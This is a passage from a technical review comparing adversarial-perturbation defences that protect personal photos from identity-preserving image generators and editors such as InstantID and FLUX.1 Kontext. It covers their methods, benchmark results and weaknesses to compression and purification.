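DLADiff reports lower scores than IDProtector, but it allows larger changes to the photo. Jia and colleagues start with a photo that already carries their perturbation against fine-tuning, which has a budget of 7/255. They then compute a second perturbation on the aligned face, with a budget of 11/255, until the encoders' similarity score falls below a set threshold. They use this order because computing the fine-tuning perturbation last could erase the one aimed at the encoders.

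With both layers, the ArcFace similarity between the protected and original photos fell to between 0.07 and 0.09. Generated faces scored 0.038 to 0.039 with IP-Adapter FaceID and 0.049 to 0.058 with InstantID, close to the score for two unrelated people. The second layer is responsible for these low scores. With only the first layer, the scores were 0.398 and 0.618, in the same range as the four older defences in that test.

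The comparison with those older defences is uneven, because DLADiff's two layers can move a pixel in the face by up to 18 levels out of 255, while the rivals' single layer can move it by at most 7. Jia and colleagues respond by comparing image quality. Their protected photos have a PSNR of 35.06 decibels, and the rivals' range from 34.5 to 35.2, so a typical colour value moves by about 4.5 levels in every case.

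This answers only part of the objection. PSNR is an average over the whole picture, but the second layer is confined to the face, where people look first, so a photo with an ordinary PSNR can still have its most noticeable changes there. The comparison also didn't allow the competing methods an extra 11/255 of perturbation.

So the numbers don't allow a fair ranking of the methods, but they do support the narrower claim that a perturbation can almost completely change ArcFace's output for a face. The rivals' smaller budget probably matters little for this claim, because their perturbations barely changed the output, and scaling them up would be unlikely to bring the similarity down to 0.09.

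The extra budget may be unnecessary. Song and colleagues' per-photo variant brought InstantID down to −0.166 with 9/255, so computing a separate perturbation for each photo may matter more than a few extra levels. Testing this would require running DLADiff's second layer, IDProtector and IDProtector's per-photo variant on the same photos at the same budget, which neither paper does.

The DLADiff test also made the defender's task easier in two ways. The photos in the zero-shot test were already aligned and shrunk, so the perturbation didn't have to survive those steps, as it would on a full-size upload. And the target encoders were probably among those that Jia and colleagues used to compute the perturbation. Zhang and colleagues rate DLADiff's evidence as "static", their lowest grade for robustness, because no zero-shot test included any processing of the photo after release. They credit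 it with outside validation from ten volunteers, but the volunteers rated only pictures from fine-tuned models, so their ratings aren't evidence about the second layer.

### Steering the generator as well

IDGuardian, which Xiong and colleagues presented at the CVPR computer-vision conference in 2026, adds a second target. It attacks both the stage where the system extracts the person's identity from the photo and the stage where it injects that identity into the image being generated. IDGuardian perturbs each photo using projected gradient descent with a budget of 8/255 and 200 steps. The surrogate model is a version of IP-Adapter that runs on SDXL.

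The attack on extraction is the familiar sum, here over CLIP and FaceNet, a face-recognition network. For injection, Xiong and colleagues use the generator's own noise predictions. At each step, the program takes the photo's compressed version, mixes in noise at a random level and has the generator guess that noise twice, once with the clean photo's embedding as a condition and once with the protected photo's embedding. The difference between the two guesses gives a direction:

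$$S^* = -\frac{1}{\sigma_t}\Big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, y_{\text{protected}}) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, y_{\text{clean}})\Big)$$

Here $y$ is the embedding and $\sigma_t$ is the noise level at step $t$. In their account, $S^*$ points away from images the clean identity would produce and toward images the protected identity would produce. The program scales $S^*$ and the gradient of the encoder sum to the same length, combines them, and uses the result to update the pixels.

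Their main test used photos of 50 people from VGGFace2, at 224 by 224 pixels. The identity scores below are again averages over three networks. They include scores for IDProtector, which Xiong and colleagues ran on the same photos, and for a version of IDGuardian that uses only the encoder sum.

| System | No protection | IDProtector | IDGuardian, encoder sum only | IDGuardian, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
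| IP-Adapter | 0.382 | 0.291 | 0.175 | 0.036 |
| IP-Adapter on SDXL | 0.582 | 0.425 | 0.167 | 0.126 |
| BLIP-Diffusion | 0.336 | 0.263 | 0.255 | 0.220 |
| InfiniteID | 0.675 | 0.603 | 0.536 | 0.444 |
| PhotoMaker | 0.327 | 0.240 | 0.213 | 0.142 |
| InfiniteYou | 0.673 | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.301 |
| DreamBooth (fine-tuning) | 0.525 | 0.402 | 0.497 | 0.336 |

The two IP-Adapter systems, both closely related to the surrogate, lose 91% and 78% of their score. IDGuardian tends to help less the further a system is from IP-Adapter. InfiniteID keeps about two thirds of its score, possibly because, unlike the surrogate, it injects the face through a mixture of cross-attention and self-attention. At 0.444, it still makes closer likenesses from protected photos than IP-Adapter or PhotoMaker make from unprotected ones. The protection also weakens at higher resolution. On 512 by 512 pixel CelebA-HQ photos,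 the protected score measured with ArcFace was 0.100 for IP-Adapter and 0.269 for its SDXL version.

The encoder sum alone barely protects against DreamBooth (0.525 to 0.497), as expected, since DreamBooth doesn't use those encoders to learn the face. Adding the steering term lowers the score to 0.336. Conversely, Anti-DreamBooth is weak against ArcFace-based systems. Together, these results suggest that a photo needs a perturbation component aimed at each kind of system.

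It is less clear whether the steering term works for the reason Xiong and colleagues give. $S^*$ is a small grid of numbers in the generator's compressed space, not a slope with respect to the photo's pixels. The program stretches the grid to the size of the photo, keeps its first three channels and treats them as red, green and blue, although those channels don't correspond to colours. Stretching also makes the pattern smooth and blotchy, and smooth patterns tend to survive resizing, so the term may help partly by making the perturbation coarser. A control run with a random pattern of the same smoothness could distinguish the two explanations.

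In a human comparison of more than 50 cases, 92% of responses picked IDGuardian's output as the one least like the original person. IDGuardian therefore beat the other defences, but the comparison doesn't show whether viewers would still have recognised the person.

### Two tests of IDProtector that disagree

Song and colleagues found that IDProtector cuts IP-Adapter's identity score by 66% on CelebA and 48% on VGG Face. Xiong and colleagues found a smaller drop of 24% in the average score, from 0.382 to 0.291. In their test, IDProtector did no better than AdvDM (0.286), which was not designed to target an encoder.

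If the second result is right, training a network against these encoders achieved very little. However, most of the gap between the two results comes from how each group measured likeness. Song and colleagues used ArcFace alone, while Xiong and colleagues averaged ArcFace, FaceNet and VGG-Face. Xiong and colleagues report the three scores separately in their appendix, so the two tests can be compared on ArcFace.

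| Test on IP-Adapter | Judge | No protection | IDProtector | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDProtector paper, CelebA, 512×512 | ArcFace | 0.176 | 0.060 | 66% |
| IDProtector paper, VGG Face, 224×224 | ArcFace | 0.201 | 0.105 | 48% |
| IDGuardian paper, VGGFace2, 224×224 | ArcFace | 0.337 | 0.206 | 39% |
| IDGuardian paper, VGGFace2, 224×224 | VGG-Face | 0.331 | 0.266 | 20% |
| IDGuardian paper, VGGFace2, 224×224 | FaceNet | 0.477 | 0.417 | 13% |
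| IDGuardian paper, CelebA-HQ, 512×512 | ArcFace | 0.410 | 0.254 | 38% |

With the same face recognition model, the same image size and similar photos, the reductions in face similarity are 48% and 39%. Differences in prompts or in the choice of 50 people could easily produce that gap. The results vary more between face recognition models. Measured with FaceNet, IDProtector hardly changes the person in the picture, and on InfiniteID the reduction is 22% with ArcFace, 8% with FaceNet and 3% with VGG-Face.

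IDProtector trains its perturbations to fool ArcFace and also evaluates them with ArcFace, which may make them look more effective than they are. IDGuardian trains against FaceNet, and its lowest score on IP-Adapter also comes from FaceNet (−0.023, compared with 0.067 from ArcFace and 0.064 from VGG-Face). All three scores are low, though, so the choice of evaluation model doesn't explain IDGuardian's lead on IP-Adapter.

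The 66% on CelebA is harder to reconcile with the 38% on CelebA-HQ. The network was trained on CelebA photos, which may have helped it on new photos from the same collection. The results on PhotoMaker differ even more, with IDProtector cutting the ArcFace score by 54% in one test and 11% in the other. The two groups can't have been running PhotoMaker in the same way, because its unprotected ArcFace score on celebrity photos is 0.265 in the IDProtector paper and 0.693 in the IDGuardian paper.

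Both groups were promoting their own methods, and researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than a rival's. Xiong and colleagues at least used a copy of IDProtector with similar strength, at a PSNR of 32.10 decibels against 32.15 in the original paper. The safest reading is that IDProtector cuts IP-Adapter's score on unfamiliar photos by roughly 40% to 50% when ArcFace computes the score, and by much less when other networks do.

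### Seconds per photo

IDGuardian gives stronger protection than IDProtector but is much slower. Xiong and colleagues measured 47 seconds per photo for IDGuardian and 0.42 seconds for IDProtector, so an album of 500 photos would take about six and a half hours with IDGuardian and three and a half minutes with IDProtector. (Song and colleagues reported 0.17 seconds for IDProtector, presumably on different hardware.) The per-photo variant of IDProtector would need more than three weeks for the same album.

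IDProtector must be trained before it can protect any photos, which took ten days on four chips. With the same 40 chip-days of compute, IDGuardian could protect about 74,000 photos, ignoring differences between chips. A social network with billions of uploads would quickly save more compute than the training used. An individual would never need to train the network, because someone else could train it once and share it.

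Per-photo methods are easier to adapt to new encoders than IDProtector. The defender adds another term to the sum and runs the program again, while someone has to retrain IDProtector's network first.

These methods are fast, but none is widely used. Zhang and colleagues reviewed IDProtector, DLADiff and Adapter Shield and concluded that no defence of this kind had shown sustained use outside research. Of the three, they graded IDProtector and DLADiff highest for real-world evidence, IDProtector because it was tested on specified commercial services and DLADiff because it used volunteers.

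### Letting trusted people through

A perturbation that blocks everyone also blocks uses the owner wants. Alice may be happy for a friend to put her in a birthday card with InstantID, but with IDProtector she can allow this only by sending the friend an unprotected copy. Adapter Shield adds a password to permit such uses.

The method has two stages. First, a small network called an encryptor takes the embedding of Alice's face and her password (a list of numbers as long as the embedding) and produces a new embedding as different from the original as possible. A decryptor recovers the original when given the same password. Jia and colleagues trained the two together, rewarding accurate recovery with the right password and penalising recovery with a wrong one.

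In the second stage, the program perturbs the photo so that the encoder's output is close to the encrypted embedding. This changes the objective from pushing the embedding away to pulling it toward a chosen target. A stranger who feeds the photo to InstantID gets a portrait of whoever the encrypted embedding describes. Alice's friend runs the encoder on the same photo, passes the result through the decryptor with the password, and gives the recovered embedding to the generator.

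With a perturbation budget of 11/255 on 200 test faces, the similarity between the embeddings of protected and original photos fell to 0.142 for IP-Adapter FaceID's version of ArcFace and 0.069 for InstantID's. Computing a perturbation that worked on both encoders took about 40 seconds per face. With the right password, the decrypted embeddings had similarities of 0.99 and 0.97 to the originals.

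Those last two figures may overstate what the friend receives. They seem to describe decrypting the encrypted embedding directly, but the friend's decryptor works from an approximation, because the photo only has to bring the encoder's output to a similarity of at least 0.75 with that embedding. The friend also needs a generator that allows a decryption step between the encoder and the picture. Open-source systems allow this, but a commercial website generally wouldn't.

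The password protection is weaker than that of an ordinary password because random guesses sometimes work. In an early version of the encryptor, one password turned every face into almost the same embedding (a similarity of 0.996 between different people). Jia and colleagues fixed this by adding a training term that spread the embeddings out, but some random passwords then began to succeed. For faces, 1.5% of random guesses recovered an embedding with a similarity of at least 0.8 to the original, and for paintings, 5% did.

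The effect on security is large for a password system, although Jia and colleagues describe it as slight. If each guess has a 1.5% chance of success, someone who had obtained the decryptor, a scenario they consider, would have about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent guesses. Zhang and colleagues count the random-password test as limited evidence of resistance to an informed attacker, and classify Adapter Shield as a laboratory prototype.

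## Perturbations aimed at in-context image editors

Attacking the identity encoder works against a system like InstantID because the system receives the face only as a short list of numbers. An in-context editor such as FLUX.1 Kontext uses tokens from the whole photo, so it has no such list to corrupt.

A defender can still attack the autoencoder. PhotoGuard's simpler version changes the photo until its compressed form resembles that of a plain grey image, and EditShield pushes the compressed form away from the original's. Both predate these editors. Newer defences mostly target a later step, where attention carries details from the photo into the new picture.

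### How the likeness gets into the new picture

For a photo of 512 by 512 pixels, FLUX.1 Kontext uses 1,024 photo tokens, each covering 16 by 16 pixels, another 1,024 tokens for the unfinished new picture, called the canvas, and 512 for the instruction. The canvas starts as random noise and changes at every denoising step, while the model receives the same photo tokens each time. Within a step, all the tokens pass through 57 layers, and in each layer every canvas token divides its attention among all 2,560 tokens, in shares that add up to 1. A canvas token where the mouth will be might give 0.2 to the instruction, 0.3 to the rest of the canvas and 0.5 to the photo, mostly to the mouth there.

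*DeContext as Defense* (Shen, Cui and Yang, 2025) describes two experiments on how much the edited picture depends on attention from the canvas to the photo. The first used a perturbation that raises the editor's training error, much as AdvDM does for older generators. The edited pictures came out slightly blurred and oddly lit, but the face stayed clear, and on VGGFace2 photos the identity score fell only from 0.78 to 0.60. The second used an unprotected photo and deleted that attention while the editor was running. The output followed the text and had nothing to do with the person.

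An image owner can't change an attacker's editor, so DeContext looks for a perturbation that makes the attention shrink.

### DeContext reduces the attention

DeContext's score is one minus the average share of attention that canvas tokens give to the photo:

$$L = 1 - \text{mean}_q\Big(\sum_k a_{qk}\Big)$$

Here $a_{qk}$ is the attention from canvas token $q$ to photo token $k$. The sum is the share of one canvas token's attention that goes to the photo, and the mean is over all canvas tokens, the chosen blocks and the attention heads in each block. If the average share drops from 0.5 to 0.1, $L$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The program changes the pixels by projected gradient descent to raise $L$.

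The photo's owner doesn't know what instruction the attacker will type, so DeContext draws one at random from a pool of 60 for each of its 800 updates. She also doesn't have the attacker's unfinished image, so DeContext substitutes pure noise and uses only the start of generation, when the image really is almost pure noise and, by Shen and colleagues' measurements, the photo has the most influence. The result also depends on which blocks the perturbation targets. FLUX.1 Kontext has 19 blocks that process text and images with separate weights, followed by 38 that process them together. Attacking the 19 left an identity score of 0.52, while attacking the first 25 or so of the 38 brought it to 0.13.

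In the main test, with 50 people from each face dataset, the identity score fell from 0.78 to 0.16 on VGGFace2 and from 0.79 to 0.12 on CelebA-HQ. Face-detection software still found a face in every picture. Some instructions were harder to defend against, such as asking for the person to look at a mirror, where the score fell only from 0.72 to 0.36. On a second editor, Step1X-Edit, the score fell by about 75% to 86%, depending on the instruction.

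Shen and colleagues also list Anti-DreamBooth and AdvDM among the methods they outperform, but they tested those against DreamBooth, so the comparison changes both the attacker and the defence. Huang and colleagues, a rival group, provide better support. They reran DeContext for their NullEdit paper and also found a large drop, from 0.455 to 0.141 on Step1X-Edit and from 0.556 to 0.254 on Qwen-Image-Edit.

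DeContext removes the person's likeness fairly reliably when the owner computes the perturbation on the same editor that the attacker uses. It doesn't try to stop the edit, so the attacker still gets a realistic picture that follows the instruction, but it shows somebody else.

### VETO scatters it

Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues (2026), in *VETO*, try to make the attention indiscriminate instead of small. Their measure is entropy, which is low when attention concentrates on a few patches and high when it spreads evenly:

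$$H = -\sum_j a_j \log a_j$$

Suppose a canvas token spreads its attention over four photo patches as 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The entropy is 0.25 + 3 × 0.23 = 0.94. If the attention were split evenly, the entropy would be 1.39, the maximum for four patches.

Equal weights do damage because a canvas token receives a weighted average of the patches' values. If the mouth patch has the value 10 and the other three have 2, the first set of weights gives the canvas token 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, which comes mostly from the mouth. With equal weights, every canvas token gets 4. The new picture then contains a vague average of the photo and no information about which part goes where.

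VETO applies this in both directions, because the photo's tokens also attend to the canvas and change as they pass through the blocks:

$$L_{\text{VETO}} = H(A^{c \to x}) + H(A^{x \to c})$$

Here $c$ is the canvas, $x$ is the photo, and each $H$ is the entropy summed over all attending tokens.

In the real editor, the photo's attention weights don't add up to 1, because the text and canvas also receive attention. If the photo's total share is $m$ and $q$ is how that share is divided among the patches, the entropy is $mH(q) - m\log m$. With half the attention on the photo, the uneven split above scores 0.82 and the even one 1.04. Cutting the photo's share to 0.1 while keeping the split even gives only 0.37. VETO therefore rewards more attention to the photo as well as a more even spread, so its objective conflicts with DeContext's.

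It also handles the two unknowns differently. In place of a pool of guessed instructions, VETO uses an empty one. And in place of a pure-noise canvas, it uses a noisy copy of the protected photo itself:

$$c_t = (1-t)\,E(x+\delta) + t\,\eta$$

$E$ is the autoencoder, $\delta$ the perturbation, $\eta$ random noise and $t$ the noise level, from 1 (pure noise) down to 0. The real canvas gradually comes to resemble an edited version of the photo, so a noisy photo approximates it better than pure noise does for most of the process. Using a noisy photo also gives the program another path from the attention back to the pixels, through the canvas. On Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2, following the path through the photo's own tokens instead raised the attacker's success rate by almost 19 percentage points. On FIBO-Edit, a smaller editor from Bria, the choice of path made no difference to the success rate.

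VETO takes about 70 seconds to protect a photo against FLUX.2, using 100 updates on one data-centre chip. DeContext takes nearly three minutes with the same number of updates. VETO needs about 34 gigabytes of graphics memory and DeContext about 66, so neither would run on a phone.

### Results on VetoBench

Identity scores can't show whether an edit was carried out, so Grebe and colleagues built VetoBench, a set of 300 tasks that each pair a generated source image with an instruction. A third of the edits are harmless, a third would damage someone's reputation and a third add graphic violence. In each group, half the edits change something within the original scene, such as adding an object, and half place the subject in an entirely new scene. The people are fictional so that no real person appears in the harmful edits.

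The judge was Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model that accepts images. It counted an edit as successful only if it followed the instruction, changed nothing else important, kept the person or object recognisable and had no serious visual defects. A convincing picture of someone else therefore counted as a failed edit, which favours defences like DeContext.

Each method perturbs the photo differently, so the same budget can produce more visible changes with one method than with another. For each method and editor, Grebe and colleagues picked the budget that best combined a low edit success rate with a low LPIPS, a neural network's estimate of how different two images look (0 means identical).

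| Method | FLUX.2 budget | Same scene | New scene | FIBO-Edit budget | Same scene | New scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | none | 78.67% | 83.33% | none | 67.33% | 48.67% |
| PhotoGuard | 12/255 | 18.00% | 6.00% | 32/255 | 35.33% | 28.00% |
| EditShield | 8/255 | 6.00% | 5.33% | 32/255 | 10.67% | 24.67% |
| DeContext | 32/255 | 20.67% | 42.00% | 16/255 | 5.33% | 25.33% |
| VETO | 4/255 | 0.67% | 6.00% | 12/255 | 5.33% | 14.67% |

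The new-scene columns matter most for personalization. On FLUX.2, VETO lowers the edit success rate from 83.33% to 6.00% with changes of at most 4/255, while DeContext lowers it only to 42.00% at 32/255. Human raters gave similar success rates, 7.33% for VETO and 50.67% for DeContext.

DeContext is somewhat better than the full test suggests, because that test gave every method 100 updates and DeContext normally uses 800. On a sample of 30 tasks, the longer run cut DeContext's rate on FLUX.2 from 40.0% to 6.7% at 32/255, and from 46.7% to 13.3% at 12/255. It also made the perturbation much easier to see, raising LPIPS from 0.206 to 0.507 at the larger budget, and took more than 22 minutes per photo. VETO still did better, reaching 6.7% on the same 30 tasks at an LPIPS of 0.044.

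Entropy may not account for all of VETO's protection. Grebe and colleagues replaced it with DeContext's goal of shrinking the photo's share and kept the rest of VETO. On FLUX.2's new-scene tasks, the edit success rate was then 5.33%, slightly lower than with entropy, so VETO's advantage over DeContext on those tasks seems to come from its other changes, such as the noisy-photo canvas and the choice of block. Entropy mattered more for edits within the scene, where the swap raised the success rate from 0.67% to about 11%, and on FIBO-Edit, where it raised the rate by roughly 19 points on each kind of task.

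The older autoencoder attacks evidently work better against some editors' autoencoders than others. On FLUX.2, EditShield and PhotoGuard do surprisingly well, roughly matching VETO on new-scene tasks, though they change images more visibly (LPIPS of 0.16 and 0.22, against 0.05 for VETO). On FIBO-Edit, both needed perturbations of 32/255, which leave obvious marks, and still let about a quarter of new-scene edits through. PhotoGuard did even worse in a separate test on FLUX.1 Kontext, where 78.0% of edits to portraits protected at 12/255 succeeded, compared with 82.0% for unprotected photos.

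FIBO-Edit is also harder for VETO to block, and DeContext sometimes protects better against it. Edits within the scene succeeded 5.33% of the time with either method. DeContext caused slightly less distortion, but human raters preferred VETO (12.67% against 20.00%). On AnyEdit, a set of ordinary edits such as replacing an object, 9.00% succeeded with DeContext and 13.33% with VETO, and human raters also ranked DeContext ahead. Before FIBO-Edit starts drawing, a vision-language model writes a structured description of the photo and the planned change. Grebe and colleagues suggest that this description may help the editor find the right parts of the photo even after VETO has scattered the attention.

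On 40 tasks with real photographs, VETO reduced FLUX.2's success rate from 75.0% to 2.5%. A single perturbation computed on both FLUX.2 and FIBO-Edit, at 12/255, limited their success rates across VetoBench to 1.67% and 7.67%, respectively. These figures apply to a photo that reaches the editor exactly as the owner saved it. JPEG compression alone undoes nearly all of VETO's effect at 4/255.

### NullEdit changes what the instruction means

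Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit both process the photo with a vision-language model and an autoencoder. NullEdit attacks only the vision-language model, which also processes the instruction. The aim is for the editor to receive a good copy of the photo and, in effect, an instruction to change nothing.

The program stores two readings of the clean photo, one with a real instruction (such as a request to make the person smile) and one with an instruction to make no change. It then looks for a perturbation that moves the protected photo's reading away from the real edit and toward no edit:

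$$L = \text{sim}(h_{\text{protected, edit}},\, h_{\text{clean, edit}}) - \lambda\,\text{sim}(h_{\text{protected, edit}},\, h_{\text{clean, no edit}})$$

Each $h$ is the vision-language model's output, and sim is cosine similarity averaged over tokens. Huang and colleagues found that neither term works alone. Moving away from the edit reading blocks the edit but ruins the picture. Moving toward the no-edit reading does little, because both readings describe the same photo and are nearly identical. For example, if the edit reading were (10, 1) and the no-edit reading (10, 0), their similarity would already be 0.995. Subtracting one similarity from the other mostly cancels what the two readings share, so the perturbation can target the small part that carries the edit.

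With $\lambda$ below 1, software found no face in more than 93% of the outputs, but with $\lambda$ above 1, the edits largely went through.

The default budget is a large 16/255, and the program averages over eight instructions. Huang and colleagues used EditReward, a model trained to grade edits, to score how well each output followed its instruction. On CelebA-HQ portraits, Qwen-Image-Edit scored 0.964 without protection, 0.552 with DeContext and −0.897 with NullEdit. For Step1X-Edit, the scores were 0.592, −0.230 and −1.218. Ten volunteers also gave NullEdit the top mark for stopping the edit in 73.7% of trials.

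NullEdit aims to keep the person in the picture and remove the edit, so a high identity score is a good sign, the reverse of the usual reading. On Step1X-Edit, the score rose from 0.455 for ordinary edits to 0.550. An exact copy of the photo would score 1, so the output is a natural-looking portrait close to the original but not identical to it.

NullEdit kept more than 90% of its effect on four instructions it had not been given before (a worried expression, a hat, smoky make-up and a city street). This was a fairly easy test, because the eight it had been given were also expressions, accessories and backgrounds. The effect might differ for a request to put the person in a completely different scene. NullEdit also needs an editor whose vision-language model reads the photo, so it cannot be used against FLUX.1 Kontext. *DiE-VL* (2026), which proposes a newer defence through the vision-language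 model, argues that existing methods, including NullEdit, fail when the same protected photo must withstand both a change of editor and ordinary image processing.

### Copying as Defense turns the attention up

*Copying as Defense* (Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues, 2026) seeks the same outcome as NullEdit, but through attention. It objects to DeContext because attention shares must add up to 1, so whatever the photo loses goes somewhere else. For the canvas token that gave 0.2 of its attention to the instruction, 0.3 to the canvas and 0.5 to the photo, removing the photo and rescaling raises the instruction's share to 0.4 and the canvas's to 0.6, doubling the instruction's influence.

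FLUX.1 Kontext still produced plausible pictures that followed the instruction when its attention to the input photo was set to zero in the early blocks. When all the attention was forced onto the input, it reproduced the input instead, whether that was a photo or a plain black image.

Their other objection concerns full-body photos. In a close-up, the person may cover 92% of the photo's tokens, but in one full-body example the person covered 31% and the face only 49 of 1,024 tokens, about 5%. DeContext lowers the average attention over the whole photo. If attention started out even, that average could fall by 95% without any change to the attention on the face.

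The proposed perturbation pushes each canvas token's share of attention on the photo, $m$, toward 1 by penalising $(1-m)^2$ in the early blocks. Squaring penalises low shares disproportionately, so two canvas tokens with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 have an average penalty of 0.41, compared with 0.25 when both shares are 0.5. The program uses an empty instruction and can stop after the early blocks, so 1,000 updates take about 11 minutes on FLUX.1 Kontext, while DeContext takes 16 minutes for 800 updates.

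The test used 20 portraits and 30 generated full-body images, with 15 instructions per image and a perturbation budget of 12/255. The figures are edit success rates as judged by Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model.

| Editor and photos | No protection | PhotoGuard | DeContext | Copying as Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Kontext, portraits | 82.0% | 78.0% | 21.0% | 16.0% |
| FLUX.1 Kontext, full body | 81.6% | 81.8% | 24.9% | 5.1% |
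| FIBO-Edit, portraits | 80.0% | 82.3% | 59.7% | 18.3% |
| FIBO-Edit, full body | 81.8% | 81.3% | 66.4% | 56.4% |

The gain is large for full-body photos on FLUX.1 Kontext and small for portraits, as the argument about face size predicts. The pattern reverses on FIBO-Edit, where more than half of full-body edits still succeed. The simple attack on the editor's training error did better there, at 47.6%.

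Abdel Magid and colleagues also report that, with everything else equal, reducing attention to the photo left edit success at 80.7%, while increasing attention lowered it to 5.1%. The comparison used the early blocks, where Shen and colleagues had already found that reducing attention works poorly, so it isn't decisive evidence against DeContext. In its own later blocks, DeContext lowered edit success to 24.9% on the same images. In Grebe and colleagues' swap on FLUX.2, reducing attention in the very first block worked well, which suggests that the effect of reducing attention also depends on the editor.

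The output is often a damaged copy of the photo, not the faithful one the method's name implies, so the perturbation does more than make the editor return the photo unchanged. On FLUX.1 Kontext, the identity score between original and output was 0.33 for portraits and 0.27 for full-body images, while a faithful copy would score close to 1. On FIBO-Edit the scores were below 0.2, and some outputs had visible artefacts. The damage hardly matters to the photo's owner, who may even welcome a spoiled face.

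### What the attacker is left with

Before DeContext, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed protecting only the face instead of trying to prevent the edit. They introduced this approach with FaceLock in *Edit Away and My Face Will not Stay*, arguing that nobody can anticipate every instruction, so it is better to allow the edit and make sure the face in the result is no longer the owner's.

A perturbation that fooled a face-recognition network directly was almost useless, because the editing process removed it. In one example, the edited face still scored 0.901 against the original, compared with 0.972 without protection. Computing the perturbation through the editor's autoencoder, so that the face would change when the autoencoder compressed and rebuilt the photo, lowered the score to 0.273, but the person still looked the same to the eye. The face changed visibly only after a term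 for differences in general visual features was added.

Across 25 instructions on InstructPix2Pix, an older editor, FaceLock cut average face similarity from 0.833 to 0.315, compared with 0.590 for PhotoGuard and 0.641 for EditShield. FaceLock's advantage was greatest when the instruction changed only the background. In those edits, PhotoGuard barely lowered similarity, from 0.896 to 0.837, while FaceLock lowered it to 0.362. Wang and colleagues warn that FaceLock may need adapting for newer generators of the same type as FLUX.1 Kontext.

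| Method | What the perturbation disrupts | What the attacker usually gets |
|---|---|---|
| FaceLock | The face, as the autoencoder rebuilds it | The requested edit with a different face |
| DeContext | How much attention goes to the photo | The requested edit, showing a realistic stranger |
| VETO | Where in the photo the attention goes | A failed edit, with the change missing, the person altered or other parts of the picture wrong |
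| NullEdit | The vision-language model's reading of the instruction | A natural picture close to the original photo |
| Copying as Defense | How much attention goes to the photo, in the opposite direction | A copy of the photo, often a damaged one |

For nonconsensual intimate images, it matters greatly whether a defense puts a stranger's face in the edited image or prevents the edit. FaceLock and DeContext still leave a sexual image, and people may believe it shows the victim if it keeps her hair, clothes or living room, or if the attacker posts it with her name. Huang and colleagues make a version of this argument against both methods. When NullEdit and Copying as Defense work, they avoid the problem because the harmful content never appears.

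Huang and colleagues also call their result stealthy because nothing in the output looks corrupted. This seems unlikely to fool an attacker for long. An attacker who asks for a change and gets the same photo back knows that the edit failed, and can try another editor or process the photo first. An image of a believable stranger might satisfy an attacker who had never looked closely at the victim, but most attackers know their victim's face.

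The published results don't establish which method is strongest. The NullEdit, VETO and Copying as Defense papers all test against DeContext, but none tests either of the other two new methods. DeContext's own results also vary between papers. At 12/255 on FIBO-Edit, it let through 10.00% of same-scene edits and 29.33% of new-scene edits in Grebe and colleagues' test, but 59.7% to 66.4% in Abdel Magid and colleagues'. The two tests used different tasks, numbers of updates and AI judges.

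Grebe and colleagues point out that an editor can always draw whatever the instruction describes without help from the photo, and no perturbation of this kind can prevent that. A private person's face is hard to put into words, so her photo is the attacker's only good source. Perturbations protect a celebrity less, because the editor may have learned the face in training and could produce it from a name.

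## Image processing and deliberate removal

Nearly all the scores so far come from photos that reached the attacker's model exactly as the owner saved them. Photos posted online rarely arrive unchanged. Websites shrink and compress them, people share screenshots, and an attacker who suspects a perturbation can try to remove it first.

### Why a public photo may not stay protected

The pessimistic argument is that the person protecting a photo acts once, while an attacker can keep trying newer tools to remove the protection. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues point out in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (2026) that once somebody removes the perturbation from a copy, nothing can secure that photo again.

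If each new removal method has an independent 20% chance of working on Alice's portrait, the chance that at least one of ten methods works is about 89%. Real methods resemble each other, so the actual chance would be lower, but it can only rise as more methods appear. Bob can also tell when a method has worked, because he knows what Alice looks like.

Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *BlurGuard*, explain why Alice is worse off than the people who usually design such perturbations. In older research on fooling image classifiers, purification was the defence, and it often failed because attackers could study a purifier and then design a perturbation to get past it. Photo protection reverses the sides. The perturbation comes first and can't change, and the purifier comes later. Kim and colleagues write the owner's problem as

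$$\min_{\hat{x}}\; L\big(\text{purify}(\hat{x})\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \text{purify}(\hat{x}) = \arg\max_{y \,\text{near}\, \hat{x}} \log p(y)$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the protected photo, $L$ measures how well the unwanted edit works, and $p(y)$ is how likely $y$ is as a natural photo. An ideal purifier outputs the most natural image close to the protected photo. Alice's original is one of the candidates because the perturbation is small. If the protected photo is less natural than the original, a good enough purifier can recover something like the original.

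Kim and colleagues conclude that a lasting perturbation must leave the photo at least as natural as it was. Even that might not be enough, since the purifier could output a third image more natural than either the original or the perturbed photo. No real purifier computes $p$ exactly, but image generators approximate it increasingly well.

*Purify Once, Edit Freely* (Zhao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) argues that a generator can remove a perturbation that doesn't affect it. A classifier that the perturbation doesn't affect leaves it in the picture, but a generator rebuilds the picture and can output a clean copy. Every model that Alice didn't plan for is therefore a possible removal tool. Bob needs it to work only once, because he can then give the clean copy to any editor, including the one Alice defended against. He may even remove the perturbation by accident, since ordinary software may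 rebuild the image on its way to the editor.

### Compression, resizing and screenshots

JPEG compression divides a picture into small blocks, describes each block as a mix of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the amount of each pattern, most heavily for the finest ones. With a rounding step of 20, an amount of 47 becomes 40 and an amount of 9 becomes 0. Perturbations consist largely of faint, fine patterns, so rounding can remove much of them. Shrinking a photo averages neighbouring pixels, so raising one pixel by 8 and lowering the next by 8 cancels out. A screenshot can damage a perturbation in both ways, since the screen shows a resized photo and the phone saves it as a new file.

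In *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?*, Sun, Lan and colleagues (2026) measured this damage on 100 celebrity portraits, simulating the handling in software instead of posting the photos on real sites. For the four tested defences that target editing tools, they compared each tool's output from the protected photo with its output from the clean photo. The table gives the PSNR between the two outputs in decibels. A higher value means less protection is left.

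| Defence | As saved | Compressed | Halved in size | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Forgery | 23.94 | 28.04 | 28.30 | 28.25 |
| DF-RAP | 12.93 | 16.35 | 25.62 | 27.37 |
| FaceShield | 21.78 | 22.76 | 21.83 | 22.20 |
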